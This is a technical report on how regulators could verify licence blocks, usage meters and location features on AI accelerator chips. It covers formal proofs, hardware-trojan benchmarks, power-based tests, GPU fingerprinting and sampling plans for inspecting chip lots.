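IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes a project that applied this to OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust. The researchers examined the controller for its one-time-programmable memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation. They found a potential leak, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch. However, the researchers tracked the tags in simulation, so the analysis covered only the inputs they simulated.

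Formal verification replaces individual inputs with a proof about all of them. Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees*, used it to check whether untrusted blocks on a chip could interfere with trusted ones. Their software compares two copies of the chip's hardware description. The trusted parts start in the same state and both copies receive the same outside inputs, but the untrusted blocks may behave differently in each. The software then tries to prove that

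same trusted state and same inputs ⇒ same trusted outputs from then on.

If the trusted outputs ever differ, only the untrusted blocks can have caused the difference. This is a mathematical version of an intervention test, and it covers every input and every route. Simulating a chip's entire period of operation would be impossible, so the software starts from an arbitrary state, checks a few clock cycles and uses induction to extend the result to any length of time.

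Mehmedagić and colleagues tried the method on OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, after adding an access-control mechanism and two potentially malicious blocks. The design had almost 14 million bits of internal state, but they could leave most of these out by replacing whole blocks with their connections to the rest of the chip. The work took about three person-months, including the time to design the access control, and 19 rounds of checking and repair. The final proof took about 18 hours on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

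The method found eight weaknesses, some of them in the new access control. One was in OpenTitan's original code, where a malicious block could send an unrequested reply. This could make a counter of pending requests wrap around below zero, which blocked a trusted processor from communicating until the next reset. The researchers didn't have to think of this attack in advance, which is the method's main advantage over testing a list of known bypasses.

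This kind of proof would help show that nothing outside a licence block can change its decision. For connection, the verifier also needs to prove that the arithmetic depends on the decision. One way would be to compare two copies of the accelerator that have no licence and hold different workload data, with no calculations in progress. If *v* is the "licence valid" signal and *r* is the content of the arithmetic units' result registers, the property is

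*v*₁ = *v*₂ = 0 throughout ⇒ *r*₁ = *r*₂ throughout.

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ differed at all, the chip would have some way to process data without a licence. The property covers the result registers rather than the chip's outputs because an owner might legitimately read stored data back from an unlicensed chip.

A proof applies only when its assumptions hold. Because the analysis starts from an arbitrary state, it can raise false alarms about states that the real chip never reaches, so engineers have to add conditions that exclude those states. They may also exclude unrealistic inputs, such as a debugging request during a sensitive operation. The verifier has to review these conditions because a dishonest designer who wrote them could hide a back door in one of the excluded cases. Mehmedagić and colleagues also assume that the trusted blocks are not malicious, and their proof does not cover firmware.

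The analysis can also guide the physical tests. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (Meza and Kastner, 2023) shows how to turn a hardware description into a graph of its information flows and the conditions under which each occurs. A verifier could use such a graph to list the routes into the arithmetic units and choose a workload to test each one.

All three analyses of OpenTitan concern the design, and two of them explicitly work on the hardware description, which comes before the netlist. Further checks are needed to show that the netlist is equivalent to that description and that the chip matches the netlist. The second of these checks requires imaging the chip. If a foundry added the OR gate that overrides the licence, the proof would still be correct for the design but would not apply to the manufactured chip.

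### Features that only report

A usage meter or location circuit doesn't stop the chip from computing, so a verifier can't test it by checking whether it blocks computation. The verifier must instead test whether the report changes when the chip's activity or location changes. This is harder because a false report can look just like a true one, so the verifier needs an independent way to know the chip's actual usage or location.

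For a meter, the verifier can repeat the logic test with known workloads of many different sizes and fit a line to the results:

reported operations = *a* + *b* × actual operations.

A correct meter has a slope *b* of 1 and an offset *a* close to zero. The verifier should fit a separate line for each kind of arithmetic, because a meter that missed integer operations could still have a slope of 1 for floating-point ones.

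A decoy meter might estimate the number of operations from the program's instructions instead of counting them in the arithmetic units. To expose this, the verifier could run a program whose number of loop iterations depends on the data, and calculate the correct total beforehand on a separate machine. A decoy that based its estimate on a fixed number of iterations would report the wrong total.

Measuring power use offers a second check once the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other analogue sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre does in total, then comparing that with the declared workloads. They list predicting a workload's power signature as an open problem, so for now this check would probably catch only large amounts of undeclared computing.

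To test a location circuit, the verifier can put sample chips in known places and check the reported distances from several servers. Moving a chip 300 km directly away from a server should add at least 2 milliseconds to the shortest possible round trip. Ordinary internet traffic takes longer, so some methods convert delays to distances using typical network speeds. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private fibre line could exceed those speeds and make a chip seem closer than it is. The test should therefore include the fastest connection the owner could plausibly get.

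The verifier can also look for copied keys by switching off a chip at random and continuing to send challenges to its address. If correctly signed replies still arrive, another machine has the key. A careful owner would stop the copy from replying while the real chip was under inspection, so a lack of replies is weaker evidence that the key has not been copied.

### Designs that make connection easier to show

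A designer can reduce the number of routes that the verifier has to check. Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that sits on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The guarantee processor uses it to monitor or control everything that passes through. The verifier could then treat the accelerator as a black box and concentrate on showing that there is no other way in. The prover would also have to reveal less of the design.

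An interlock needs a slightly different intervention test, because the accelerator may keep working on data it already holds after the interlock withholds permission. Its power draw could therefore stay high for a while even if the feature is genuine. The verifier should check that no new work enters and that no results leave through any of the chip's external connections, including debugging ports.

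The interlock's location determines how much it controls. Petrie and Aarne consider placing it on the accelerator die, on a separate die beside it, in the memory, or in a component outside the chip such as the network controller. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes per second over the link that leads to the wider network. An interlock in the network controller therefore has much less data to handle, and owners could add it to existing machines. But it wouldn't control work that stays inside one server, so the verifier would have to test a workload small enough to run on one server.

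Encryption could make a bypass less useful. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, interlocks encrypt the data that accelerators send to each other, and the guarantee processors control the keys. If somebody wired an accelerator around its interlock, it couldn't read data from the others, though it might still work alone. A server-management module that plugs in beside the main data path is easier to replace than an interlock, but Petrie and Aarne note that its readings may be easier to falsify.

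Petrie's embedded blocks also make it easier to show that the feature is connected to the accelerator, because each block performs the work it controls. Removing a block or cutting its output should damage the calculation, not let it run without permission. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so the verifier can remove permission by restarting the chip instead of waiting for a licence to expire.

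To prevent execution bypass, Petrie recommends auditing the layout to ensure that several blocks control each computing and routing path. This redundancy makes the chip more secure but could hide missing connections from a simple test. If three blocks should control a path but only one does, withholding every licence still stops the path.

The verifier could avoid this problem by licensing every block except one. Each block checks its own licence, so the part of the calculation that depends on the unlicensed block should fail, even if other blocks on the same path are licensed. At ten seconds per block, testing all ten thousand would take about 28 hours per chip.

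## From small test circuits to AI accelerators

Nearly all published detection rates come from tests on circuits that would take up a tiny fraction of an AI accelerator, and many of those circuits existed only in simulation.

| Study | Circuit | Process or platform | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (MERO) | Eight benchmark circuits of about 1,000 to 6,500 wires | None | None | Simulated |
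| Gohil and colleagues (DETERRENT) | Benchmarks, including a processor of 23,511 gates | None | None | Simulated |
| Agrawal and colleagues | AES and RSA circuits | None | None | Simulated |
| Jin and Makris | DES circuit of about 3,150 gates | None | 990 clean and 800 altered, all simulated | Simulated |
| Vakil and colleagues (LASCA) | Three benchmarks of 6,000 to 114,000 gates | 32 nm | 100 simulated chips per speed group | Simulated |
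| Aarestad and colleagues | Array of 4,000 test cells | 65 nm | 45 fabricated | Measured, with emulated trojans |
| Liu and colleagues | AES circuit with a radio transmitter | 350 nm | 40 fabricated | Measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AES circuit | FPGA | 10 boards | Measured |
| Thummala and colleagues | Microcontroller running AES firmware | Commercial microcontroller | 1 | Measured |
| Dorschel and colleagues | Four digital chips | 90 to 28 nm | 4 fabricated | Electron-microscope images |

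The largest benchmark has 114,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, an H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates, about 175,000 times as many, although a large share of the transistors store data instead. None of these studies took side-channel measurements on a chip that was both large and modern.

A trojan's size relative to the circuit around it often matters more than its absolute size. Nguyen and colleagues detected triggers that were 0.27% of the size of an AES circuit, but found it much harder to detect them at 0.08%. One of Petrie's licence blocks would take up about 0.00005% of an H100. For the block to make up 0.27% of the circuit area that a probe measures, the probe would have to respond only to a square about 0.4 millimetres wide. The coil in Tahghigh and Salmani's experiments was 1.5 millimetres across.

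The effect of a smaller manufacturing process is also hard to predict. Puschner's team missed half of the altered gates on the 28-nanometre chip but none on the three older chips. Dorschel and colleagues explain that the team couldn't tell how much of this difference came from the chips' gate designs and how much came from poorer images and the way the changes had been made. Extending the trend to a leading accelerator would therefore be a guess.

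### Doubts about the standard benchmarks

Many researchers take their trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with trojans already inserted. Its developers want researchers to be able to compare detection techniques on the same examples (*Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017).

Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, checked 83 of the 106 designs and concluded that only three were effective hardware trojans. To count as effective, a design had to meet four conditions:

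- It works as its specification describes.
- It does something malicious that an attacker could deliberately activate.
- It stays hidden from anyone who reviews or tests the design.
- It survives synthesis, the step that turns source code into gates.

One of the designs, AES-T800, is designed to leak an encryption key after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in order. It did so when Krieg simulated the source code. After synthesis, the trigger fired as soon as the circuit came out of reset, because the code had produced memory cells that update independently of the clock. The trojan also needs an extra output that a customer would have no reason to connect, and without that connection, design software may delete the whole trojan as useless logic.

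Other designs have the opposite fault. Krieg used a logic solver to search for inputs that would activate the triggers in some of the netlists, and in almost all cases found none. No logic test would trigger such a trojan, whatever inputs it used.

The count of three out of 83 is strict because failing any one of the four criteria rules a design out. Ten trojans in a serial-port circuit failed at least partly because the rest of the circuit couldn't send data, although Krieg says the trojans themselves worked, stayed hidden and survived synthesis. Some of the stealth failures involve extra source files, which don't affect measurements of a finished chip. A trojan that can never trigger is also a reasonable test for a method that looks for dormant circuits. But by a count of the individual results, 36 designs did not survive synthesis, and a detector tested on their source code may have learned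 to find something that would never be in a finished chip.

Trust-Hub's developers don't seem to have published a direct reply, but other researchers have responded by building new benchmarks. *Trojan Playground* (2023) inserts trojans automatically, on the grounds that Trust-Hub covers only a small part of what an attacker could do and lacks the most advanced attacks. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) objects that researchers know each trojan's location and size, so they can tune a detector until it does well. It offers a set that mixes clean and altered circuits. A test of methods for confirming governance features could use the same idea, with one team building genuine features and decoys and another judging them without knowing which is which.

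Detectors that learn from examples have a further problem. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) points out that their accuracy depends on their training data, which is mostly from Trust-Hub. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*. They used 16 netlists with 49,124 gates, of which 340 belonged to trojans. The netlists come from only five host circuits, most of which appear in several versions that differ mainly in the trojan.

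When Xiao and colleagues pooled all the gates and held back a random sample for testing, one common type of machine-learning software found 85% of the trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. When they held back every version of one host circuit instead, the software found 39% and wrongly flagged 0.31%. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most trojan gates and most of its alarms are correct, fell from 0.914 to 0.460. In the first test, the software had in effect been trained on the gates it was tested on. All but two of the 46,628 clean gates in host circuits with several versions shared a name with a gate in another version.

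Five host circuits are too few to predict how much accuracy would fall on other circuits, and Xiao and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about industrial designs from their experiment. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.31% would produce 62 million false alarms in a netlist of 20 billion gates, but only 31 in a licence block of 10,000 gates, which an engineer could check by hand.

A high detection rate can also come from a detector that flags almost everything. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* recalculates the results of an earlier detector whose reported detection rate on Trust-Hub was 82.6%. Only 5.13% of its alarms were correct, so it raised about 18 false alarms for every correct one.

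These criticisms apply most directly to software that reads netlists and to logic tests for unknown triggers. They matter less for an on-off test of a governance feature, because the verifier knows the command and can test the real chip, though the chip itself makes that test difficult.

### What changes on a real accelerator

Nvidia's H100 has a die of about 814 square millimetres, and its server version can draw up to 700 watts. TSMC makes the chip on the 4N process. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators join two large dies in one package and have 208 billion transistors.

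Suppose a governance feature draws 10 milliwatts while it checks a licence, which is one part in 70,000 of the chip's full power. With a 0.8-volt supply, the feature would add about 12 milliamps to a current of nearly 900 amps.

Voltage regulators near the chip adjust that current to hold the voltage steady, and nearby capacitors supply short bursts. A probe on the cable that feeds the regulators therefore picks up a delayed and smoothed version of the chip's activity, along with the regulators' own switching. A probe between the regulators and the chip gives more detail but must measure hundreds of amps spread over many connections.

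The chip also changes its clock speed and voltage as its workload and temperature change. Dynamic power rises with the square of the voltage, so a 0.1% increase in voltage adds about 0.2% to the power. At 700 watts, this is 1.4 watts, 140 times the feature's contribution. The verifier should lock the clock speed where the chip allows it, but the prover's firmware usually controls that setting.

Stacked memory adds activity unrelated to the feature. Its chips must keep refreshing their contents, which draws current in regular bursts even when no program is running.

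A heat sink or liquid-cooled plate covers the die, where an electromagnetic coil would have to go. An inspector can take the cooler off, but then the chip can't safely run at full power. Taking it off could still work for a test that leaves the arithmetic units idle, if a fan or a thinner cooler can remove the remaining heat.

Finally, good chips of the same model differ in which parts work. Manufacturers put spare units on a large die and disable the faulty ones, so that a small defect doesn't waste the whole chip. The computing hardware in Nvidia's accelerators is made up of many copies of one unit, the streaming multiprocessor. According to *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026), the L40, a data-centre GPU, has 144 of these units on its die and 142 enabled. There are 10,296 ways to choose the two disabled units, and chips with different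 units disabled will have different electromagnetic maps.

Disabled units complicate an inspection of Petrie's ten thousand blocks. If the blocks were spread evenly over a die like the L40's, about 139 would be in disabled units and might not respond. A prover who had left out other blocks could claim that those were in disabled units too. The verifier would need a record of each chip's disabled units and would have to check that those units can't compute.

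### An estimate for a 700-watt chip

The on-off test from power fingerprinting can be scaled up to a chip of this size under four assumptions:

- The chip draws 700 watts.
- The feature adds 10 milliwatts throughout each "on" trace.
- Each trace gives one average power reading, with 1 watt of random noise that is independent from trace to trace.
- The equipment records 1,000 pairs of "on" and "off" traces per second.

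Only the first is a published specification. The others are round numbers chosen for illustration.

To reach a separation *d* between chips with and without the feature, the verifier needs

*N* = 2 × (*d* × *σ*_m / *δ*)²

pairs, where *σ*_m is the noise and *δ* is the feature's power. For a separation of 5, this is 2 × (5 × 1/0.01)², or 500,000 pairs. Recording them takes about eight minutes. With a threshold halfway between the two cases, the false acceptance and false rejection rates would each be about 0.6%, if nobody is imitating the feature.

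If power were proportional to transistor count, 10 milliwatts would correspond to about 1.1 million transistors, perhaps a small security module. One of Petrie's blocks would draw 0.35 milliwatts, so testing it alone would take about 408 million pairs, or nearly five days. Running all ten thousand blocks at once would draw 3.5 watts, so five pairs would be enough.

Eight minutes is a best case because the noise on a real accelerator is unlikely to be independent. How much this matters depends on the pattern the noise follows.

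Slow drift is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose the chip warms up during the test and its power rises steadily by 10 watts over the eight minutes. If the verifier takes all the "on" traces first and all the "off" traces afterwards, warming will make the two averages differ by about 5 watts, or 500 times the feature's power. If the verifier instead alternates between "on" and "off" traces every half millisecond, that difference falls to about a hundredth of a milliwatt.

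Alternating introduces a new risk, because a voltage regulator or the memory's refresh cycle might have a rhythm close to that of the test. Successive on-off differences would then resemble each other and carry less new information. For a simple model in which each difference has a correlation *ρ* with the one before, the number of effectively independent pairs is roughly

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*).

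If *ρ* is 0.98, the verifier needs 99 times as many pairs. Putting the "on" and "off" traces in random order would largely prevent this increase.

Random order doesn't help with an error that the "on" command itself causes, because it recurs every time. If *τ* is the typical size of this error, the separation becomes

*d* = *δ* / √(2*σ*_m²/*N* + *τ*²),

which can't exceed *δ*/*τ*. An error of just 5 milliwatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the chip's power, limits *d* to 2 however long the test runs. The verifier could reduce the error by sending a dummy command during the "off" traces, such as a message of the same length that the chip rejects before it reaches the signature checker.

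The most useful improvement is to idle the arithmetic units. If that cuts the chip's power from 700 watts to 100 and the noise falls in proportion, *σ*_m drops to 0.14 watts and the test needs only about 10,000 pairs. An idle chip should also warm up less and change its clock speed less often.

| Change to the assumptions | Pairs needed for *d* = 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 8 minutes |
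| The feature is active for only a tenth of each "on" trace | 50 million | 14 hours |
| Successive differences have a correlation of 0.98 | 49.5 million | 14 hours |
| The "on" command causes an error of 5 milliwatts | No number is enough | Not applicable |
| The arithmetic units are idle and the noise is 0.14 watts | 10,000 | 10 seconds |

The times range from seconds to hours, so the test is worth trying. Its success probably depends less on the number of traces than on how well the verifier can keep everything else on the chip the same. Engineers could find out by measuring an existing accelerator while its security processor checks a signature.

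### Signals from working accelerators

Large changes in activity are easy to detect on real accelerators. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, from data such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the accelerators' cores were. The software worked where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads. Ansari also found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. A training run can use most of an accelerator's 700 watts, so success at this task is little evidence that the same methods could detect 10 milliwatts.

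Other measurements identify what kind of accelerator did a calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes how different GPU models round numbers slightly differently, which reveals the GPU model but not the individual chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports a similar method that needs only a finished AI model's weights. Training starts from random numbers, and common software divides the work of generating them among the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. This leaves a pattern in the weights that depends on the number of multiprocessors, which is 132 on Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 on its Blackwell chips. A research group called UnemploymentLabs used this pattern to argue that several Chinese developers had trained models on Blackwell chips. The method doesn't show where the chips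 were or which individual chips were used.

Timing measurements can distinguish individual chips. The L40 study measured how long each streaming multiprocessor on two L40s took to read from the chip's shared cache. The averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But when the chips were compared multiprocessor by multiprocessor, the differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise, and software told the chips apart every time. The differences come from both process variation and the position of the disabled units.

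Such a timing map can also stay stable while the chip is working. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured two Blackwell GPUs, loading one of them with 60 to 90 gigabytes of data at full utilisation. Each chip's later maps correlated with its first at 0.9998 or higher. However, the two GPUs were different products, so they were easy to tell apart.

### Fingerprinting individual H200s

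In November 2026, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* reported that an experiment had produced unique identifiers for Nvidia H200s from small physical variations and random numbers. The article doesn't name the study, but it is probably *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which fits the description.

Tee and Happel want location checks to rely on a chip's manufacturing variations instead of a secret key that the owner might extract. As with a physical unclonable function, the manufacturer or regulator registers each chip before sale by recording its responses to a set of random seeds. A server later sends the chip one of those seeds and checks both the response and how long the chip took to reply.

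The fingerprint records the order in which threads reach a shared counter. One thread in each streaming multiprocessor waits briefly and then tries to add one to the counter, and the number it reads shows its place in the order. That order depends partly on small timing differences within the chip. The program repeats this process over many rounds and joins the results. The seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so a stored response to an old seed is useless for a new one.

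Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. Matching a single run to the closest registered fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

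These are impressive results for a program that needs no special equipment, but the experiment was small. Choosing the closest match also assumes that the right chip is among the 24. An unregistered chip would have a closest match too, so a verifier would need a limit on how different two fingerprints may be. The accuracy figures don't give the false acceptance rate for such a limit. Tee and Happel say the method still needs tests on more chips and seeds, after transport and restarts, and at different temperatures.

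Speed is a more serious problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel warn that an owner who made the program run faster could use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. Cutting the run time by 5% would save 145 milliseconds, enough for light to make a round trip to a point 21,750 km away, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth. The check would therefore need a much shorter program or good evidence that nobody can speed it up.

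Registration also takes time, because the server should use each seed only once. Weekly checks for ten years would need 520 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registering one chip would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

### Identity and contents

Even a perfect version of this method would not confirm any of the three claims about a governance feature, because it measures differences between chips of the same design. Confirming that a feature is present means checking something all those chips should share. In the terms used for power measurements, an identity fingerprint is based on a chip's process variation, *p*, while a presence test has to remove *p* to find the feature's contribution, *δ*.

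If Nvidia had agreed to put a licence block in every H200 and then left it out, the 24 chips would still have had distinct fingerprints. Registration would have recorded chips without the block, and later matches would have shown only that they were the same chips. The race measures how quickly the streaming multiprocessors reach a shared counter, which a licence block need not affect.

An identity fingerprint is still useful after an inspection because it could reveal that somebody had swapped a chip that passed. However, the pattern of working units affects the chip's timing, so the fingerprint could also wrongly suggest a swap if the manufacturer had disabled another faulty unit during a repair.

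New firmware could leave the shared counter's timing unchanged, so the verifier would have to check the firmware separately each time.

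## An inspection plan with numbers

Suppose a regulator has to approve a lot of 100,000 accelerators, each of which should contain a licence block in a small security module. The fastest tests miss some kinds of cheating and imaging destroys the chip, so the regulator could test every chip quickly, measure a random subset more carefully and take a few apart for imaging. Nuclear inspectors also combine methods. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers three types of measurement, and sampling with more than one method. Nobody seems to have publicly tried such a plan on AI accelerators, so the one below is a proposal, and its times and error rates are assumptions or estimates.

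### The plan for one lot

The regulator and the prover first agree on the claims, including what share of the arithmetic may run without the licence. The prover then hands over the netlist, layout, firmware and fuse settings. Both sides keep a digest of each file, so neither can change the files unnoticed after seeing a test result.

They also need a complete list of the chips, because a random sample can't include a chip missing from the list. Ansari describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

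| Stage | Chips | Purpose | What the regulator must trust | Pass rule | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and design files | None | Settle what the chips should contain, and check the declared connections | The analysis software and the list of chips | The files agree with each other, and the design has no route around the licence | Ask for corrected files before testing any chips |
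| Logic and intervention tests | All 100,000 | Find chips whose feature is missing, disabled or disconnected | The source of random challenges, the host computer and the power meter | Every answer is correct, and the arithmetic stops without a licence | Quarantine the chip and test it on another bench |
| Side-channel measurements | 3,000 at random | Compare the chips in use with the imaged ones | The probe, the recording equipment and the random selection | The fingerprint falls within limits set from the imaged chips | Run longer tests, then image the chip if they don't explain the result |
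| Imaging | 10 of the 3,000, at random | Check the circuit and its wiring, and establish the reference | The microscope, the image software and the laboratory's staff | No confirmed difference from the layout, in the block or along the licence wire | Image the same place on another chip, and reject the lot if the difference recurs |
| Resolving disagreements | All flagged chips | Separate test errors from bad chips | A second laboratory with its own equipment | A further test explains every flag | Suspend approval and investigate |

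The laboratory should keep a few of the measured chips intact as working standards, so that it can check its equipment later.

A short test might take ten minutes per chip, so 100 test stations running day and night would test every chip in seven days. Testing every combination of arithmetic unit, number format and operating mode takes about 15 hours per chip, so the regulator could do that for 300 random chips in another two days. Side-channel measurements at half an hour per chip would take ten benches just over six days. Imaging ten security modules of one square millimetre each would take one microscope 9 to 16 days, plus the time to remove layers and trace the licence wire. The ten chips destroyed would cost $300,000, at $30,000 each.

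Ten clean images are strong evidence about the masks that printed those chips but weak evidence about rare bad chips. With 95% confidence, they rule out only lots with more than 26% bad chips. If all 3,000 fingerprints match those of the imaged chips, the upper limit on the share of bad chips falls to about 0.1%, provided that the measurement would have detected a bad chip.

### How many chips to sample

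The International Atomic Energy Agency measures the performance of a sampling plan by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material (Krieger and Burr, *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*). A chip regulator would similarly have to decide how many unlicensed accelerators would matter.

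If a share *q* of the chips is bad, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one bad chip with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips are bad (*q* = 1%), testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the test detects only 80% of the bad chips it examines, *q* in the formula falls to 0.8% and the required sample grows to about 370. The table gives sample sizes for a 95% chance of detection in a lot of 100,000 chips.

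| Bad chips in the lot | Sample if the test catches every bad chip | Sample if the test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | About 300 | About 370 |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| 10 (0.01%) | About 26,000 | About 32,000 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 95,000 | No sample is enough |

The formula is approximate because it ignores that each chip drawn leaves one fewer in the lot. For 100 bad chips, the formula gives a sample size of 2,995, while the exact figure is about 2,950. The difference matters more when the sample is a large part of the lot, so the last two rows allow for it.

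A larger lot needs a larger sample if the number of bad chips that matters stays the same. Finding at least one of 1,000 bad chips in a lot of a million takes a sample of about 3,000 chips, ten times as many as in a lot of 100,000.

Other industries have standards for choices like these. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) treats the test's ability to detect a pest as a separate parameter from the confidence level, as the table does. For lots that inspectors judge one at a time, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) generally accepts about a 10% risk of passing a lot at the quality limit, twice the 5% used here. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) says inspectors commonly use 99% confidence for plants that people will grow and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. At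 99% confidence, the sample of 300 accelerators would increase to about 460. NAPPO also warns that sampling cannot prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level.

The inspector must choose the sampled chips individually. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators sit in servers of eight, and the 1,000 bad ones fill 125 of those servers. An inspector who picks 38 servers at random and tests all 304 chips has a 32% chance of finding a bad one, compared with 95% for 304 chips chosen individually. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* has a separate method for pests that occur in clusters. Inspecting whole servers may still be worthwhile if removing single chips is slow, but the regulator would need to inspect about 300 servers to reach the same 95% chance.

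### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose the tests on every chip catch 80% of bad chips and wrongly reject 0.5% of good ones. The table shows what the regulator would see.

| Bad chips in the lot | Bad chips flagged | Good chips flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Bad chips that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 500 | 14% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 495 | 62% | 200 |

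A flag therefore means different things in different lots, and the regulator doesn't know in advance which row applies, though the total number of flags gives some indication. A good lot should produce about 500 flags, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 45, so 580 would look suspicious. But if the false rejection rate were actually 0.58%, a good lot would also produce about 580. Measuring that rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 80,000 chips already known to be good. A modest excess of flags can therefore justify more tests but not an accusation.

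ISO's sampling plans specify an acceptance number, the most failures a sample can contain for the lot to pass. When the prover may be cheating, this number should be zero, but only for failures that a further test has confirmed. If every flag counted as a failure, a sample of 300 good chips would fail 78% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would almost always fail.

Retesting chips that fail also gives bad chips a second chance to pass. A bad chip with a 20% chance of passing one test has a 36% chance if it is retested after a failure. A better rule is to test each chip twice, run a third test if the results disagree, and accept the majority result. If the errors are independent, only about 7 good chips in the lot would fail instead of 500, and a bad chip's chance of passing would fall to 10%.

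Thummala and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold of their microcontroller screening method to the number of suspect parts a laboratory can examine. This is sensible for a company checking its suppliers. A regulator should first decide how many bad chips may pass, then pay for enough laboratory capacity, because otherwise a small budget would lead to a high false acceptance rate.

### When tests fail together

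Repeating a test helps only if the error changes from one attempt to the next. A good chip that leaks an unusual amount of current will probably fail the same power test every time.

Different tests can also make the same mistake. If a bad chip passes test A with probability *a* and test B with probability *b*, its chance of passing both is

P(A and B) = *a* × P(B, given that the chip passed A).

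This equals *ab* only if passing A doesn't change the chance of passing B. When both tests miss a share *a* of the bad chips and their results have a correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

P(A and B) = *a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*).

If two tests each miss 10% of bad chips and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two tests together miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 they miss 10%, so the second test adds nothing.

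Decoys can make the tests' misses perfectly correlated. Suppose 90% of bad chips lack the licence block, and the other 10% have a decoy containing an exact copy of it. A logic test, a power fingerprint and an image of the block would each catch all the chips without the block and none of the chips with decoys. Each test misses the same 10% of bad chips, so 1 bad chip in 10 would pass all three, not the 1 in 1,000 that multiplying the miss rates gives. A prover who knew the plan would put a decoy in every bad chip, and all of them would pass.

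The plan therefore needs tests that examine different things. The intervention test detects a simple decoy. If the decoy's firmware also idles the chip, inspectors can detect it by forcing the licence signal to 0 or tracing that signal's wire.

The regulator can estimate the miss rate of the whole plan by putting imitations made by a separate team through every stage. If the plan caught 30 out of 30 imitations, its miss rate for others of that kind would be below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

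Designers can use the same principle inside the product. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and accepting the majority result. If one manufacturer hid a backdoor in its processor, the other two processors would outvote it. But if all three manufacturers used the same flawed design, the processors would all give the same wrong answer.

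### Checks during production

Finished chips are hard to inspect partly because the inspector wasn't there when the factory made them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body, member states or both also oversee production, with a focus on the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), earlier in the same series, describes an enclosure around this processor and the AI chip. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both, including the signing key, and could also trigger fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

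The proposed production checks include the following:

- Where feasible, factory equipment makes only the standard design unless the international body's representative authorises another.
- Cameras and resident staff, for example one person from each major bloc, watch every facility involved.
- An organisation other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor.
- Processors from each production line go to randomly assigned test facilities, in tamper-evident packaging.
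- A random sample of finished devices, such as 1 in 1,000, undergoes extensive tests, including a test of the self-disabling mechanism. Laboratories image the sampled chips, or a random subset of them.
- Each customer receives a random mix of devices, so nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch.

Aarne and Petrie correctly calculate that sampling 1 device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Their formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the probability that the sample includes at least one compromised device, where *p* is the sampling rate and *n* is the number of compromised devices. Their footnote mistakenly describes it as the probability of including none, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 37%.

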